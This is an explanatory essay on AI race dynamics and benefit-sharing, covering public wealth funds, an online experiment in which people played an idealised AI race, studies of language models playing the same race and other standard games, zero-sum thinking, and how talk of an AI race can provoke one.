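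Trading access for restraint does little for countries that could never have built frontier AI. They have no restraint to offer, so their claim to the benefits has to be a moral one. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI but would share the risk if someone built superintelligence. They argue that fairness entitles her to share the benefits too.

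In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) go further, arguing that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from transformative technology, whether or not it puts them at risk. They base this on human rights, the duty to do good, the luck of where people are born, the shared history of knowledge behind every invention, and unfairness in the world economy. They admit that some of these arguments have limits. The human rights argument, for instance, loses its force once people's basic needs are met.

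Lives can depend on whether an inventor shares a design. The Chamberlen family of London developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while women and babies died in births that the forceps could have made safer. In 1959 Volvo let every carmaker use its new three-point seat belt for free, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that such belts have saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Because designs are non-rival, Volvo could keep using its own and gave up only royalties and perhaps some advantage over its competitors. A company that released the weights of a frontier AI model would give up the same things, but unlike the seat belt, the model might also help criminals.

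Little of this has become policy. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI governance still lacked systematic ways to share the benefits. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) point out in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China shapes which benefits each country gets. Dennis and colleagues report that some Trump administration officials want to spread American AI abroad to counter the influence of rivals. That could help recipient countries, but a leading country that uses access to win allies has less reason to offer it to its main competitor, whose restraint matters most.

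### Public wealth funds

A government that doesn't want to rely on companies' promises can tax the companies or own part of them. A public wealth fund holds shares and other assets for a country's citizens and can pay them a dividend. Norway's fund, built from oil income, was worth over $1 trillion by 2020. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982.

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculated how productive AI would have to become before the American government's share of AI income could pay for transfers worth 11% of national output, about the size of a basic income for everyone. If the government collects about 15% of that income, as it does today, AI would have to be five to seven times as productive as today's automation at the tasks machines can do. If it collects 33%, AI would have to be only 3.2 times as productive.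 Full public ownership would lower this to about 1.5 times if costs stayed the same, but Nayebi warns that the further gain would be smaller if AI were expensive to run or to make safe. At today's rate of collection, transfers worth 5% of output would require AI to be 3.3 times as productive.

These are thresholds, not forecasts, and the model assumes that AI creates no new kinds of work. Its main lesson is that a government can do a lot by collecting more of the income, without waiting for better AI. Singapore and Abu Dhabi already collect some of the gains from industry by owning assets, and a government that owns shares doesn't have to pursue profits that companies move abroad.

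Nayebi also found that monopoly makes the transfers easier to fund, because there are larger profits to collect. But allowing a monopoly for this purpose would usually leave the public worse off. In the market with ten users, a government that allowed a monopoly and took a third of its profit would collect 70, while users would lose 260 in consumer surplus. If competition already gives users most of the gains, a wealth fund has less to distribute but is also less necessary.

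AI companies have made their own proposals. In 2021 Sam Altman suggested an American Equity Fund. Large companies would pay it 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, landowners would pay a similar tax in cash, and every adult citizen would get a yearly payment. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would owe about $31 billion in shares this year, but under the Windfall Clause it would owe nothing until it made a very large profit. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI.

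Neither proposal has become law, and no leading AI company has announced signing a Windfall Clause. Existing funds mostly hold oil money, trade surpluses and ordinary investments. The American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and claims 25% of the revenue from H200 sales to China, but it hasn't promised citizens a dividend from either. Dividends can also shrink. Alaska's governor cut the state's payment by about half in 2016, after oil revenue fell.

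National funds leave out most of the people the Windfall Clause was meant to help. Altman's fund would pay American citizens, including those who already own shares in AI companies, but would pay nothing to a former call-centre agent in Manila.

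## How people and AI models play AI race games

Sharing profits or inspecting data centres can make a race safer by changing what each side gains from racing, but only if the racers respond to the change. In the race models they do, because every team calculates its best choice exactly. Real people may misjudge the odds, copy their rivals or want to win for its own sake. Researchers have begun to test whether players respond by having people and AI systems play small versions of an AI race.

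### Two companies and a prize of £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a "technological race". In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

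Players also earned a few points in every round. Each got 1 if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who won after being unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

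Suppose two players in the 60% group are unsafe in every round. They finish level, so each gets half the prize and 2 points for each of nine rounds, or 50 + 18 = 68. Each has a 40% chance of keeping it, so the expected payoff is 27.2. Two players who are always safe get 50 + 9 = 59 for certain. The same method gives the other payoffs for players who never change their choice:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | One races alone (racer first) | Both race | Game |
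|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59, 59 | 109.4, 5.4 | 61.2, 61.2 | Both do best by racing |
| 60% | 59, 59 | 48.6, 5.4 | 27.2, 27.2 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59, 59 | 12.2, 5.4 | 6.8, 6.8 | Stag hunt |

With these fixed plans, a prisoner's dilemma requires a maximum risk between about 13% and 51%, so none of the groups faced one. In the 60% group, a player choosing between the two plans should be safe only if the rival is at least 68% likely to be safe too, compared with 3% in the 90% group. If people reasoned like the players in a race model, they would have been much more careful at 90% than at 60%.

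Players could also change their choice during the race. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe round wins the race by half a step and is worth about 102 points at a maximum risk of 60%. If the rival copies the unsafe move in the next round and both play safe from then on, they finish level, and the player who moved unsafely first can expect only about 55 points. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two plans that copy the rival's last move, one that starts safe and one that starts unsafe. With these included, racing is still the equilibrium at maximum risks of 10% and 60%, but at 90% the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy.

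### People copied their rivals more than they weighed the danger

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. The researchers had also measured how much each person liked risk by having them pick one of six gambles beforehand, and this made no difference either.

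The 10% group did take more risks. But the researchers added it later, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

The rival's previous choice seemed to matter more. Among players who were about level with their rival and had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafely in the previous round. People who started with an unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

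The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, as the paper's title claims, is weaker. Players who were ahead were more careful than those behind only if their own last move had been safe, and even that difference is statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. After an unsafe move, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again. The evidence for a link with the rival's last move is stronger, but the link shrinks by more than half in an analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless overall. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so somebody needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them.

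If the copying is real, it would help explain why the size of the danger made so little difference. It would also mean that caution can spread between rivals as well as recklessness. A company that wants its rivals to be careful would have a reason to be visibly careful from the start, since an early lapse might matter more than a later one.

### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, each play the game against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe development was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. People had chosen unsafe development 56% of the time. Google's three Gemini models chose it most often, at 73% to 83%.

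The models also responded differently to danger. These are the shares of unsafe choices at each maximum risk, to the nearest percentage point:

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

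Claude Opus 5 distinguished most sharply between low and high risk. It played unsafe in nearly every round when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Two identical players with fixed plans can't do better than this, because racing together yields slightly more than caution at 10% risk and far less at 90%. A model playing its own copy has an advantage over a government because the copy will probably make the same choice, so the model hardly needs to trust it.

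A model can match people's average behavior and still be a poor stand-in for them. Pham and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost exactly as often as people were. But the rival's last move was the best predictor of what people would do next, and it was a very weak predictor of what the model would do. People's play was also much more varied. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven typical patterns of play, people's races appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

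It isn't clear that the models understood the game, since a model can make sensible-looking moves without working out what they are worth. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that isn't among the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of questions about expected payoffs. A larger model would probably do better.

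Instructions strongly affected the models' choices. Pham and colleagues gave models one of six descriptions of their company's head, ranging from cautious to risk-loving. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, appetite for risk had made no measurable difference. The researchers also wrote a description of an executive who believes that rival firms can do well only at each other's expense. Using it would directly test whether a zero-sum outlook makes a model race, but they report no results for it.

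They also ran races with three, four and five players, but the results don't settle the disagreement between the race models over whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither showed a steady trend, and adding players also changed the points available in each round.

### Turning safety risks into standard games

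*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models choose in many kinds of conflict besides races. The researchers started with 1,612 entries from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's (MIT) catalogue of AI risks and had the model GPT-5.1 pick out those in which two parties' choices affect each other. GPT-5.1 then wrote a story for each risk to match a standard game, and checked the results. This left 1,535 scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken and 317 stag hunts.

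In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival country makes the same choice. The minister's country does best if it speeds up while the rival accepts limits, and worst if the reverse happens. If both speed up, both are worse off than if both had accepted limits.

Fifteen models each played both sides of every scenario, without knowing the other side's choice. They reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61% of the time. The average hides large differences, as this selection shows:

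| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Flash comes closest to a textbook player who is selfish but trusting, since it usually defected in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the stag hunt. DeepSeek V3.2 usually defected in both. Selfishness alone can't explain that, because in a stag hunt a selfish player should defect only if it doubts the other side will cooperate. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, which is the opposite of what game theory predicts, because defecting in the prisoner's dilemma always gives a player the higher payoff.

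Changing the wording of a scenario changed these results a great deal, even though the game stayed the same. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the stories in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the share of jointly best outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium, which is to defect, about 91% of the time. A story about weapons or patients seems to focus the models on the people who might be harmed, whereas numbers seem to lead them to maximise their own score.

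Telling the models that a trusted mediator would privately advise both sides raised the share of jointly best outcomes by 31 points, from 62% for the six models tested. Messages and binding contracts helped less overall, and they made outcomes worse in chicken. The share of chicken games in which neither side gave way rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts, because models that heard the other side would swerve often drove straight on. That is the best reply in chicken, so promising restraint can encourage a rival to race.

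### Who thinks in zero-sum terms

People already have an outlook when they start a game, whereas models take theirs partly from their instructions. For *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 Americans between 2020 and 2023, asking how far they agreed with four statements. One was that when one country makes more money from trade, the other generally makes less. The other three were about ethnic groups, income classes, and citizens and non-citizens.

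People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, though far from always. Chinoy and colleagues take this as a sign of a general habit of seeing one group's gain as another's loss. (They also count negative-sum beliefs as zero-sum.) So some people may call AI competition zero-sum because they see most competition that way, regardless of what they know about AI.

Americans who think in zero-sum terms are more likely to want taxes that take from the rich and stricter limits on immigration. Zero-sum thinking also helps explain disagreements within each party. None of the survey's four statements mentions AI, but the results suggest that this thinking might be a source of support for restricting a rival's access to chips.

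It also suggests that economic experience affects zero-sum thinking. Americans whose families had moved up in income over the generations thought less in zero-sum terms. In a separate survey of 72 countries, people who had lived through faster growth in their first 20 years also thought less in those terms. These are correlations, and something else could explain them. If growth changes how people think, an AI boom that made young people richer would gradually weaken zero-sum thinking, while one that kept them out of their first jobs could strengthen it.

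### How talk of a race could start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that the story of an AI race could be dangerous, as could an actual race. Either might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They argue that a country that expects its rival to race will race too, which confirms the rival's fears.

The tables at the start show when this can happen. In the stag hunt, suppose a country thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will take care. Taking care is then worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, and racing is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, so the country takes care. If speeches and newspaper advertisements lower its estimate to 40%, taking care is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so it races. The rival sees this and races too. Both end up with 2 instead of 4, even though the technology has not changed, and each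 country's distrust of the other now appears justified.

The same talk would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is worth 1 more than taking care, whatever the country expects its rival to do. It would have the opposite effect in chicken, because a country does better to give way if it is sure its rival will race.

Talk could also change how much a country minds its rival's success. If it raised the rivalry weight ψ to 0.2, the trust needed in this stag hunt would rise to 75%, and a country that was 60% sure its rival would cooperate would start racing even though its expectations of the rival hadn't changed. This second effect would be harder to reverse, because inspections can show that a rival is keeping its word but can't change how much a country minds the rival's success.

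Ó hÉigeartaigh has since asked who spread the idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting a race with China through advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". This message can help companies win government support and avoid rules, even if it makes the world more dangerous.

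Race talk also affects policy at home, where a rival can see the results. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes the idea of a race with China as central to the Trump administration's turn towards deregulation. President Trump began by cancelling an order that had required AI companies to report basic safety information. A cancelled safety rule gives officials in Beijing evidence that American companies will be less careful, whereas they may dismiss a speech as politics.

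There is less evidence that China has responded to the talk itself. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes a feedback loop in which each side's fear confirms the other's. Its examples include China's limits on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and China's $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. But China took these steps after the United States had restricted its access to chips, and it would probably have done the same if nobody had called the competition a race. Nikita Khrushchev's missile boasts are a better example of words driving a race, because they helped persuade the United States to build missiles faster.

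### When the rivalry is real

People may talk about an AI race because there is one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly accepted this in 2018, when they wrote that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", such as companies' competition for scarce researchers and China's ambitions. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), although critical of the arms-race story, notes that in 2017 China set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The American companies' recent campaign can't have created that goal, because China had already announced it. But a country could try to lead in AI without being willing to skip safety tests.

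A warning is useful if a rival really is racing. In the stag hunt table, a country that takes care while its rival races gets 1 point instead of the 2 it would have got by racing, so it loses 1 point by wrongly trusting the rival. If it wrongly fears a careful rival and races, and the rival then races too, each country's payoff falls from 4 to 2, a loss of 2 points. With these numbers, a false alarm does more harm than misplaced trust. But if the winner gained a permanent lead and the careful country got −7, misplaced trust would lose that country 9 points. How freely officials should talk of a race therefore depends on how much the winner could take from the loser.

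Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes a different objection to the reply. Companies and countries may be going as fast as they can and calling it a race, but this doesn't show that going fast is in their own interest. That seems right, since developers in the model with the "Suicide Region" race although they expect to lose by it, and two players racing in a stag hunt would both gain if they could stop together. Two rivals may therefore be racing because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because they are in a stag hunt, or by mistake.

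### From online games to governments

The experiments can't settle which of these it is, because the researchers chose the payoffs. They can show how people behave under given payoffs, but the games differ greatly from a real race. A player who suffered a setback lost a few pounds. The players were also strangers who couldn't talk, sign an agreement or ask for an inspection, whereas governments and companies can do all three. People might respond more to a 90% risk if it threatened their lives, though the stakes in a real race would also give them more reason to fear losing the race.

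The setback in the experiment also harmed only the player who had caused it. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player can therefore do better by losing. Against a rival who always races, a player can choose safety in the first round, race in all the others and finish half a step behind. That player expects 16.6 points with no risk, while the winner expects only 11.8. Nobody could count on losing safely in a race where one side's accident might kill people on both sides. The experiment is therefore a better guide to companies that race for profit and mainly risk their own money and reputation than to a race that could end in a shared disaster.

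The study also cannot show how the word "race" affects people, because every participant read the same instructions. A direct test would give two groups the same payoffs but call the game a race for one group and a joint project for the other. Before the first move, it would ask each player what they expect the other player to do. If calling the game a race changes choices by changing what players expect of each other, the two groups should differ in both their expectations and their choices, and the effect should be strongest when the payoffs make the game a stag hunt.

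The results for language models apply more directly in one respect, because governments and companies already use them. A ministry could ask a model whether to accept limits on a weapon, and Cobben and colleagues' findings suggest that the advice might change if an official added a table of payoffs to the question. Different ministries may also use different models. When Cobben and colleagues had different models play each other, the share of jointly best outcomes was on average 6 percentage points lower than when each model played itself, and the most cooperative models lost the most.
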